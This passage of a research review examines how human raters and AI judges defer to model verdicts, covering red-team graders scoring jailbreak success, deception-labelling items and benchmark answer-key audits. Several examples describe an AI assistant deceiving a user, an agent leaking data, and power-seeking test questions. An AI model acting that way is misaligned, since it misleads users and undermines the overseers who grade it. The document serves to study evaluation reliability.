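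These raters didn't accept verdicts blindly. Someone who accepted half of them unexamined would have been right on about 86% of the sentences where the model was right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.713), and so were the raters. But that person would have been right on only 31% of the other sentences (0.5 × 0.615), compared with about 45% for the raters. Seeing the model's reasoning probably helped them catch some of its mistakes. Several on-screen warnings also told them that the verdict could be incorrect.

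Raters who saw quotations but no verdict improved where the model was right and did no worse where it was wrong. The quotations make production labelling easier without turning it into verification labelling, because the rater still has to decide what the evidence means. They aren't neutral, since the model chose them and could have left out the one that mattered. Jain and colleagues point out that the evidence may have been sound even when the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

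The evidence that verdicts do harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The harm to raters who saw reasoning and verdicts was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The overall gain from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, and an experiment with nine forms of assistance could easily produce one such result by chance.

Whether a project should hide the verdict also depends on how often the model is right. Compared with raters who saw only quotations, raters who saw reasoning and verdicts were about 7 points more accurate where the model was right and about 19 points less accurate where it was wrong. If those effects held on other sentences, showing the verdict would produce more accurate labels once the model was right more than about 73% of the time (19 / 26). Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of assistance worked better than quotations when the model was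 more confident. However, at high confidence the model was more accurate than any group of assisted raters, so asking people to label those sentences would have made the labels less accurate.

Raters who saw opposing arguments had the lowest accuracy in the table, though the difference from the unaided group could have been chance. The arguments neither misled nor helped them. Raters may have stopped reading, because this version had twice as much text as the next longest. The model also had no training in arguing for a side it didn't favour. The result still bears on the MT-Bench follow-up, because one argument with a verdict changed raters' judgements a lot, while two arguments with opposite verdicts changed them little.

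### Practice and pay

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations and took the majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%, the best result in the study. The model alone reached 87.7%, and combining it with unaided raters reached 89.3%.

Some of that last gain, from 89.3% to 91.3%, came from experience. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, while people from earlier rounds could take part again in the collection that produced the 91.3%. In a later round, unaided individuals reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the combination with their majority votes reached 90.3%, about half of the two-point gain without any assistance. That round had fewer ratings per sentence, so it may understate what practised raters could do alone.

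Among these practised raters, quotations made no detectable difference. Showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Fort and Sagot's stronger annotator similarly lost accuracy when correcting a poor draft. As people get better at a task, they make fewer mistakes that a suggestion could prevent and more correct judgements that it could overturn. Jain and colleagues didn't follow the same people throughout, so the raters who stayed may also have been better from the start.

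Paying raters more for accuracy didn't eliminate their over-reliance on the model. In a separate experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, a much stronger incentive than the chance of £0.75 in the emissions experiment. Among unaided raters, the bonus raised accuracy from about 61% to 67% on the sentences the model got wrong. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still did far worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus.

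Every form of assistance also made the raters slower, as GPT-4's suggested themes had done with crowdworkers, and search results alone slowed them most. People who spend longer on an item aren't necessarily judging it more independently.

### When the rater is a model

Developers now often use AI judges in place of these raters. A proposed answer can mislead a model too, even though a model doesn't get tired or try to please a researcher. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. It correctly answered $280 when given only the question. When asked to compare two chatbots' answers, $115 and $295, it worked through the sum, arrived at $295 and judged that answer correct.

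In a test with ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6, though it sometimes copied a mistake from the answers it could see. When GPT-4 solved each problem in a separate prompt and was shown that solution while judging, the failures fell to 3. This is close to a blind-first design, and it worked better than an instruction to think independently because GPT-4 couldn't see the wrong answers while it solved the problem.

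Position affects AI judges more clearly than people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges picked whichever reply came first in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second on 4.2%. Guessing would favour neither position, so it can't explain the difference of almost 11 points. Running each comparison in both orders solves part of the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied the order of the scores in a grading scale and found that balancing it removed the bias, but improved agreement with people only when the judge had been strongly biased.

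An earlier score can also stay in a judge's prompt when a program revises an answer after the judge scores it, then sends it back with its history attached. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of this history on eight models. Each model scored the same 20 answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt contained no history, a note that the answer was a revision, or that note with an attempt number and a random prior score below 4. With 100 repetitions for each prompt version at each of four randomness settings, the test produced 192,000 judgements, of which 185,271 were usable.

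| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The full history lowered the scores of seven of the eight judges by more than the choice of answers would explain, though only slightly for two of them. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. All eight judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

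The lower scores may have a cause other than anchoring. When GPT-4.1 judged one piece of creative writing, its average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 with the note about revision and to 4.36 with a prior score. But a prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, whereas anchoring should have made the 1.0 lower the average more. GPT-4.1 may instead have been responding to the fact that an earlier judge had failed the answer. On a summary, by contrast, each extra point of prior score raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested no prior scores above the pass mark, so it is hard to tell whether a judge moves towards any number it sees or becomes stricter when it sees signs of failure.

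Giving some weight to another judge's score is also reasonable, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the number was random. But the score supposedly described an earlier draft, so it was weak evidence about the current one.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested wrong labels, using 441 business messages that people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label to 65.8% of these when it worked unaided and to 81.5% when it saw the old label in the full history. An undercorrection rate of 81.5% looks like almost total deference, but most of those errors would have happened anyway. In the model of unexamined acceptance, GPT-4.1 accepted about 46% of the wrong labels without checking them:

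(0.815 − 0.658) / (1 − 0.658) = 0.46

For the other 219 messages, the researchers planted a random wrong label. GPT-4.1 chose that label for 11.4% of messages when it wasn't shown the label and 18.7% when it was, which puts unexamined acceptance at only about 8%. The classifier's own mistakes were probably more plausible than random ones, and they were on harder messages. A project that tests its reviewers with random errors could therefore greatly underestimate how often they accept a real model's errors.

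A warning to ignore the history worked on one task but not on another. When GPT-4.1 was given the warning, its accuracy with the planted labels was 74.4% whether or not it saw the history. With the summary, the warning stopped the value of the prior score from affecting the new score, but the average score still fell by 0.46, slightly more than without the warning. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving the history out of the prompt when the judge doesn't need it.

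## Graders of unsafe and deceptive AI behaviour

A red-team grader reads a model's reply to an attack and records whether the attack succeeded. The attacker has asked for something harmful, often with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the model's refusals. Researchers compare models by attack success rate, the share of attacks recorded as successes. The grader's screen usually shows the attacker's goal and the reply, and often an automatic judge's verdict too.

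*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five defined it in their own terms. Thirteen of the 76 used human annotation, but classifiers and language-model judges were far more common.

Wan labelled 1,040 replies under a written rule. For weapons or hacking, a reply that gave steps counted as a success even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm. Eight automatic evaluators judged the same replies, and their agreement with Wan's labels ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81. Some of the disagreements were mistakes, but others came from different definitions of harm. A grader who sees an evaluator's verdict and has no written rule may therefore adopt the evaluator's definition along with its verdict.

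### What graders see

A grader who knows that the attacker wanted a fake news story looks for one in the reply, much as ImageNet workers looked for the object named at the top of the screen. This could encourage yes-saying, but the task is still production labelling because the goal doesn't propose a label. An automatic verdict does, so a grader who sees one is doing verification labelling. Hiding the attacker's goal causes other errors. OpenAI's moderation classifier, one of the evaluators that Wan and colleagues tested, scored replies without seeing the requests. It flagged 34 replies from one model that humans had not labelled harmful, and 32 of them looked like refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

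Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, ran an early version of the task at Anthropic. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated from 0 to 4 how successful the attacker had been at making the "AI assistant say something bad". Reviewers knew from this wording that someone had been trying to do so, which might have led them to find successes, but they often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.32 with the attacker's own rating included. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted only ratings of 3 or 4 as success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Ganguli and colleagues don't say in their account of the task whether reviewers could see the attacker's rating. Widespread copying is unlikely, because reviewers who copied the attacker would have agreed with the attacker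 at least as well as with each other.

More recent studies use graders to validate automatic judges, and some hide the judge's verdict from them. Three annotators for *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), a study of attacks on models that accept images, saw only the harmful question and the reply. Their majority verdict matched the judge's on 94% of 50 replies, while annotators agreed with each other on 86% to 94%. The annotators counted 39 successful attacks and the judge counted 36, so all three disagreements were successes that the judge missed.

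Annotators for *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) had much more information. They graded 1,584 attacks on web agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as shopping on a website. They received the same information as the automatic judge: the attacker's goal, the exact condition for success, a record of everything the agent did and the final state of, for example, the shopping cart. Stating such a specific condition could lead graders to confirm it, but they can check it against the cart. The annotators labelled independently and then settled their disagreements, and their final labels matched the judge's on 88% to 91% of runs.

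Even blind labels can favour an automatic evaluator if researchers revisit only the ones it disagrees with. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* of Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), red-teaming staff at the safety organisation FAR.AI labelled 600 attempted jailbreaks. Two people independently labelled a fifth of these, with a kappa of 0.80. Where the human label differed from the evaluator's, the researchers had the attempt relabelled blind and then settled on a final label. Measured against the final labels, the evaluator was right on 89.0% of attempts, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others.

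These rates imply that the evaluator missed about 58 of roughly 245 successful jailbreaks and raised about 8 false alarms. Relabelling could correct a person's mistake where the evaluator had been right, but not a mistake they had both made. Agreement could therefore rise but not fall, as in the MT-Bench follow-up, where only raters who disagreed with GPT-4 could change their votes. The bias is probably smaller here, because FAR.AI's graders didn't have to read an argument for the opposite judgment.

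Showing annotators an automatic grader's verdicts could raise or lower the measured attack success rate, depending on the grader. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labelled 618 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. Most were replies on which the grader had contradicted itself or given no answer. The annotator called 494 of them breaches, compared with the grader's 402. The annotator gave the same label both times on 93% of the 124 replies judged twice, so the annotator's inconsistency explains only part of the gap. Annotators who deferred to this grader would have recorded too few breaches.

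In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the language-model judges tended to call safe replies unsafe. If the human raters had deferred to those judges, they would have made the same error. The human raters agreed with each other more than the researchers had expected, but the researchers still plan to raise that agreement in the next version.

### When the model helps the person checking it

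These studies measure how well graders and judges agree, but not how a grader's answers change after seeing an AI's answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared raters with and without AI help. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Each item received three judgements from unassisted raters, three from raters who saw candidate answers and three from raters who worked through pre-filled subtasks. The most common answer among each group's three judgements counted as the group's answer.

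The items came from eight datasets, and all had reference labels. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Other items tested facts, cultural knowledge, reasoning and fairness.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled them and hid the model's ranking and confidence, hoping that raters would compare the options instead of accepting the top-ranked one. Gemini 3 Flash created the subtasks by splitting each item into smaller questions, and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit these answers and had to supply any that were missing. The model then divided unresolved questions further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

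Shi and colleagues split the raters' accuracy by whether the model was right when answering alone. The figures in the middle column follow from their other results.

| Raters | All items | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, split by Sonnet's answers | 62.5% | About 76% | 36.7% |
| Saw Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | About 84% | 20.6% |
| Unassisted, split by Gemini's answers | 62.5% | About 78% | 36.2% |
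| Saw Gemini's pre-filled subtasks | 64.5% | About 89% | 21.8% |

If m is the model's accuracy, r the raters' accuracy where the model is right and w their accuracy where it is wrong, then:

overall accuracy = mr + (1 − m)w

Sonnet's candidate answers raised r by 7.3 points and lowered w by 16.1 points. These changes nearly cancelled in overall accuracy because Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, almost twice as often as it was wrong. Anyone who measured only overall accuracy would have concluded that the candidate answers made little difference.

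When people are meant to catch a model's mistakes, w matters most. Unassisted raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which to trust would have reached 78.0% accuracy. For raters who had seen Sonnet's candidates, that share falls to about 7.1% (0.347 × 0.206), and the achievable accuracy to about 72.4%. These raters were almost as accurate as the unassisted ones but much less useful as a check on Sonnet.

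In the robot tasks, unassisted raters missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans. Raters missed 18.8% when they were given candidate answers and 15.1% when they were given subtasks, although their accuracy on safe plans improved with both kinds of assistance.

The models' own mistakes could explain this pattern. On one group of robot tasks, unassisted raters correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the raters accepted. For Gemini, the corresponding counts were 20 and 8. Raters who shifted their judgements towards either model's would have approved more unsafe plans, especially with Sonnet's help.

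### Why several options didn't help

When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong and the right one was also on the list, raters chose it only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the items about preferred replies. Both tasks offered two answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time. These items may have been unusually misleading, but the raters saw both answers and didn't know which one Sonnet preferred.

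The reasons beside the answers may have revealed the ranking. In one deception item, an assistant assumed the user was male when answering a question about the user's risk of an eating disorder. When the user asked about this, the assistant said it had no information about the user's gender. The reference label is "deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed.

Sonnet was 95% confident that the message wasn't deceptive, and wrote in its reason that the assistant "correctly states" that it lacked the information. The reason for the right answer, that the message was deceptive, began "one could argue". Raters couldn't see the 95%, but the reason for the wrong answer still sounded more certain. Two of the three raters chose the wrong answer, and the third kept the right one with only moderate confidence.

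Raters sometimes agreed with the model despite their doubts. In another item, a trading program bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to a manager. The label is "not deceptive" because the program disclosed them. The unassisted raters all got this right. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates called the report deceptive, although they were less confident than the unassisted raters. A project that used only confident answers as labels might have caught this mistake, but one that counted votes would have recorded the wrong label with unanimous support.

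Subtasks had a different weakness, because the model chose both the questions and most of the answers. On the cultural items it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them. People therefore mostly checked the model's work, although splitting the task was meant to give them the parts the model was unsure of.

One item asked which of two replies better answered a user worried about the effect of streaming on writing. Gemini generated two questions, which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and filled in the same reply for both. Its output also mentioned that the two replies shared much of their text, but didn't use this. All three assisted raters accepted its choice, although the user and all three unassisted raters had preferred the other reply. The assisted raters spent between 57 and 347 seconds on the item, compared with 27 to 80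 for the unassisted raters, so they weren't simply clicking through.

Help can also mislead raters without giving them a wrong final answer. One factual item asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other Danes. Gemini got it right when answering alone, but the raters saw only its subtasks. Each rater built on a different pre-filled name and birth year and arrived at a different wrong director. Because the raters all disagreed, measuring their agreement wouldn't have revealed that they were deferring to the help.

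Some changes of mind were reasonable. On another preference item, Sonnet flagged that one reply ended with a question about a film nobody had mentioned. The user had preferred that reply, perhaps because of something earlier in the conversation, but the raters couldn't see the earlier messages, and the objection was fair given what they could see. Shi and colleagues also picked several of their examples from the items on which assistance had the largest effects, so these examples illustrate how help can mislead people but don't measure how often it does.

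### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They ran the three conditions as separate studies on Prolific in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that people were assigned to conditions at random. This matters most for the robot tasks, where 11 people made all the unassisted judgements, about 175 each. If a few of those 11 were unusually cautious, they could have raised the unassisted score on unsafe plans and lowered it on safe ones, which is the difference the researchers found.

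The study also can't show which form of help is better, because Sonnet wrote the candidate answers and Gemini wrote the subtasks. "Model right" and "model wrong" refer to the most common of five answers that the model gave when working alone, which could differ from the advice raters saw. On the factual and cultural datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters. Candidate answers cut raters' accuracy on the factual items by 26.3 points, probably in part because the advice was worse. Across the whole study, the mismatch between the model's solo answers and its advice is more likely to have shrunk the difference between "model right" and "model wrong" items than to have created it, since some "model wrong" items must have come with good advice.

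Data processing also affected the results. On the cultural items, an early version of the analysis discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of the answers from raters with subtasks. This difference produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those items until the researchers corrected it. Some reference labels were wrong too. On one transcript, raters seemed to have wrongly followed a model's "suspicious" verdict, but a second reading showed that the agent had leaked data. Faulty labels are unlikely to explain much of the fall in w, because unassisted raters would have had to agree with the wrong labels and then change their answers after seeing the model's.

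The overall pattern is still believable because Jain and colleagues also found it in a randomised fact-checking experiment, though not among raters who saw only evidence.

### Rare harms and rare mistakes

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of screens for one group and 50% for the other, and nobody was told whether their answers were right. The 10% group missed the T more often, and answered faster when there was none.

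After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, these lapses in attention accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The researchers couldn't assign people to daydream, so the lapses may partly reflect fatigue or boredom that caused misses in other ways. The low-prevalence effect can be large. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments in which untrained people missed at least 40% of targets that appeared on at most a tenth of screens.

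Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, studied a task closer to annotation, in which 803 people on a medical labelling app judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. People who received feedback on each answer missed a larger share of the melanomas when 20% of the photographs were melanomas than when 50% were. Without feedback, the difference was small, not statistically significant and in the opposite direction.

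The kind of task may explain why rarity mattered without feedback in one experiment but not in the other. A grader who reads a long agent transcript for one suspicious action is searching, like the people looking for a T, and can stop too early. A grader who judges a short reply sees the whole item at once, as with a photograph of a mole. Graders of short replies who never receive feedback might therefore avoid the effect, or even flag too much. Wolfe cites an experiment in which people judged whether dots were blue, and as blue dots became rarer, they called more of the borderline ones blue. Harm has borderline cases too, so a grader who sees few dangerous replies may start to count mildly unpleasant ones as harmful.

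Harmful replies can be rare in red teaming. Wan counted 48 harmful replies among the 1,040, or 4.6%, even though every reply was to an attack. A grader who marked every reply harmless without reading it would have been right 95.4% of the time.

Graders who check verdicts are looking for wrong ones, which can be even rarer than harmful replies. Llama Guard 3, another evaluator in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, missed 3 of the 48 harmful replies and flagged 20 others that the human labels didn't count as harmful. A grader who accepted all its verdicts would have been 97.8% accurate. The 3 missed replies were among 975 that it had called safe, so a grader checking those would have found an average of one error in every 325 replies, and could easily have stopped reading carefully long before reaching the first.

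Studies of graders usually include far more failures than this. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a model scored below 70%, and rejected a test for hidden flaws in code because a model had already scored 95.8%, so their raters saw a wrong answer on about a third of items. FAR.AI balanced much of its sample between successful and failed jailbreaks, and about 41% of the 600 attempts succeeded. Graders who do well on such samples may miss more when nearly every reply is safe or nearly every verdict is right. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, reduced misses by adding screens that contained a known target. Planted errors might therefore help graders stay alert, as well as measure how many errors they catch.

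The low-prevalence effect could also distort comparisons between models. Suppose half of one model's replies are harmful and graders miss 10% of them, while 5% of a safer model's replies are harmful and graders miss 30% of those because they are rare. The recorded rates would be 45% and 3.5%. The first model's recorded rate would be about thirteen times the second's, although its true rate is only ten times as high.

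## Reviewers who approve benchmark answer keys

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the key. Where the key is wrong, a model loses a point for a correct answer, so developers ask people to check the key before publishing it. Reviewers of one well-known science benchmark answered the questions before seeing the key, while reviewers of another could see the key from the start.

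### Specialists who answer first

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions and explained the right answers. A second specialist in the same field answered each question before seeing the author's answer and explanation, then read and commented on them. The author could revise the question, and a third specialist then repeated the process. Each reviewer's first answer was therefore production labelling.

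Across all the questions collected, the specialists matched the author's answer 65% of the time. Rein and colleagues read the comments on the other 35% and found that in a quarter of those cases the specialist had openly admitted or described a mistake. Counting these as agreement gives 74%:

0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.74

People sometimes misreport the 74% figure, which is the experts' accuracy adjusted for their own mistakes. For example, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives it as their accuracy when flawed questions are left out.

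The extra nine points are weaker evidence than the 65% because specialists who concede do so with the author's answer and argument on the screen, which is verification labelling. Many MT-Bench raters were likewise willing to change their votes after reading GPT-4's reasons. A specialist who writes "I dropped a factor of two" gives a reason others can check, but one who writes "careless mistake" may have found the slip or may just have deferred to the author. To measure how often specialists defer, the team would have had to show some of them a convincing explanation of a wrong answer.

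A reviewer can be right to accept an answer key and still miss errors in the question. The first specialist to check one question about quantum computing got it wrong, admitted a careless mistake and praised the question. The next specialist pointed out that the question wrongly gave a quantum state a property that belongs to processes acting on states. One of its formulas was also wrong. A physicist later confirmed that the author had still marked the right option.

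A reviewer's refusal to concede doesn't prove that the key is wrong, since two people in the same field can know different things. Up to 26% of the original questions may have been faulty, though the true share is probably lower.

Most developers now use only the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. A question qualified for this set if both specialists matched the key, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Most of the skilled non-experts who tried the question also had to get it wrong, even with web access and as much time as they liked.

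The model of unexamined acceptance shows how much the blind answers help. Suppose a fifth of the original keys were wrong, and specialists answer 75% of the questions with correct keys correctly and match the wrong key by luck on 25% of the others. They would then match 65% of all keys, as observed. If a question needs two blind matches, 45% of all questions pass with a correct key and 1.25% with a wrong one, so 2.7% of the surviving keys are wrong. If the same specialists had seen the key and accepted half of the answers unexamined, 11.3% of the surviving keys would be wrong. However, only 46% of questions survive the blind procedure, compared with 69% when specialists see the key. The blind procedure also works less well if question writers and specialists share a misconception, because they will then match on the wrong answer more often than by luck.

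### Five minutes a question

Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Each submission included an answer and a detailed solution, and got one to three reviews in the first round from people with graduate degrees. Reviewers were asked to check whether the answer "makes sense as a possible response", unless they lacked the background or would need more than five minutes to solve the question. The organisers estimated that a whole review would take three to five minutes.

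Reviewers saw the answer and did not have to work out their own. They could choose "Unsure" if the answer didn't convince them. In the second round, reviewers also read the first round's feedback, and their scoring guide covered difficulty and interest but not whether the answer was right.

Reviewers had less to check here than annotators usually do in verification labelling. ImageNet workers had to judge whether the dog in the photograph was a whippet, whereas these reviewers could approve an answer because it was the kind the question called for.

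A thorough check of Humanity's Last Exam would have been expensive. GPQA's specialists earned almost $100 an hour. At that rate, having two people spend an hour on each of the exam's 2,500 questions would have cost almost $500,000, about the size of its prize fund.

### Questions that models must fail

Contributors could submit a question with a written answer only if every leading model tested got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. The 50 best questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

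A wrong key, whether deliberate or accidental, helps a question pass this test, because a model's correct answer then counts as wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Suppose 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong key and all of them passed. They would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions before any reviewer saw them. This is a rough upper estimate, since contributors could try several versions of one question and models sometimes make the same mistake as the author.

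GPQA also favoured questions that people failed, but it required specialists to succeed on them, and few wrong keys can meet that second condition.

### Audits of the exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent specialists to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the contradicted share as about 29%. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its check.

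Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response. Before release, they had run two audits of 200 questions each, using the first to find and fix common kinds of imprecise question. In the second, experts disputed 15.4% of the questions, with a margin of sampling error of about five percentage points. A new review of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement on about 18%.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' reasoning, found similar problems in the exam's physics questions. Of the 99 text-only questions it closely reviewed, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

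The largest revision, Alibaba's *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked all 2,500 questions and classified each as verified, revised or uncertain.

| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 29% of answers contradicted by published research |
| Phan and colleagues, whole exam | 200 | 15.4% disputed |
| Phan and colleagues, biology, chemistry and health | A subset | 18% disputed, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
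| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16% of answers wrong or physically impossible |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 verified, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

These results measure different things. Many of the 1,143 revised questions had the right answer but a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect scores. An answer that published research contradicts may still be right, because the exam deliberately includes knowledge that contributors gained from their own experiments.

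### Were the auditors blind?

An auditor who can see the answer key may defer to it, or overcorrect while looking for errors. FutureHouse compared the official answers with the literature, so whoever made the comparison could see the key. It is unclear whether anyone answered the questions before seeing it.

Phan and colleagues recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full, which is closer to production labelling. But only disputed questions went back to the question writers for rebuttal, so rebuttals could lower the error rate but not raise it. The writers also had an incentive to defend their answers, since a prize or co-authorship was at stake. Counting a question as faulty if any reviewer objects overcorrects for this. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of right answers, at least one of them will object to 14% of the sound questions. The 18% and 25% figures come from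 the same reviews, and neither includes wrong answers that every reviewer accepted.

*HLE-Verified* combined both kinds of check. Outside specialists judged each question with its answer and explanation in view, while several models each tried it eight times given only the question. In-house experts weighed both sets of results and verified a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. This rule is deliberately cautious, so the count of 668 verified questions isn't an estimate of how many were right.

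The repair stage was less independent. Two teams of specialists proposed corrections separately, but the models that helped them were given the old answer, the old explanation and earlier model answers. The prompt also described the model as a "problem-repair expert", which encourages it to find something to repair.

One correction looks debatable. The question concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft words that the first accepts or rejects. It asked what share of the drafted words the first model should be expected to accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 1, because drafting and checking run on different GPU routines whose results differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the algorithm's theoretical value. An engineer who had seen the acceptance rate of a real system might defend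 the original answer.

### How the corrections changed scores

Models' score gains show roughly what share of the text-only questions Zhai and colleagues changed. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the text-only questions where they had changed the question or the answer, and 7.8 points on all text-only questions. Apart from random variation between runs, only changed questions can move the score, so they must make up about 26% of the text-only questions (7.8 / 29.9). Most of the other models' gains give nearly the same share.

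| Model | Changed questions, old key | Changed questions, new key | All other questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8% | 43% | 24% |

With the new key, GPT-5.2 and Grok did much better on the changed questions than on the rest of the exam. The likely reason is that many of these questions were never very hard. They had passed the difficulty test because a wrong key marked right answers as failures.

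The new keys may also lean towards the models' answers, since models helped to write them. In the treebank experiment, parsers likewise scored higher on labels based on parser output. The comparison is also slightly biased against the other questions, because they include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys. The rise in scores alone can't establish that the new keys are right.

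### What the audits can't attribute to the visible key

None of these audits measured how many wrong keys got through because reviewers saw the answer and agreed with it. The time limit could explain many of them, because reviewers who may skip any answer that takes more than five minutes to check will pass wrong ones even if seeing the key doesn't influence them. The rule that models must fail explains others, because it raised the share of wrong keys before the review began.

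GPQA's figures also suggest that very hard questions are often faulty, whoever checks them. Its specialists answered blind and still left up to 26% of the original questions in doubt, close to the range that auditors found in Humanity's Last Exam. But Rein and colleagues could use the blind answers to identify which questions to drop, whereas an approval from someone who hasn't solved the question gives much less information.

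Researchers could isolate the effect of seeing the key by giving two random groups of reviewers the same questions and the same generous time limit, but hiding the key from one group until they had answered. If both groups caught the same wrong keys, time and difficulty would explain why reviewers approve wrong keys.

### Tests that a model wrote

Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) had language models write thousands of test questions for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Many test for a tendency, such as seeking power, and the answer key records which answer would show it. For example, one question asks whether the AI will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human help, and the key labels "let's start doing that today" as power-seeking. Perez and colleagues reported that crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels.

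What that agreement means depends on whether the workers saw the model's labels. Suppose a worker judging alone is right 90% of the time on questions with two options. If workers chose their own labels, 90% agreement would imply that practically all the model's labels were right. If only 80% were right, agreement would be 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). But workers who saw the labels and accepted 62% of them unexamined would agree with 90% even then:

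0.62 + 0.38 × 0.74 = 0.90

*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 project, examined 24,500 of these questions. People had written about a third of them, and crowdworkers had spot-checked the rest. It found questions with no text, answer choices followed by "(CORRECT)", and entire answer keys that were reversed, for power-seeking and wealth-seeking.

The reversed keys probably went uncaught because someone reversed them after the check or because the spot checks missed those questions, not because workers deferred to them. Workers choosing their own labels would have agreed with only about 10% of a reversed key, and workers who accepted half of the labels unexamined would have agreed with only 55%. Either figure would have stood out among results between 90% and 100%.

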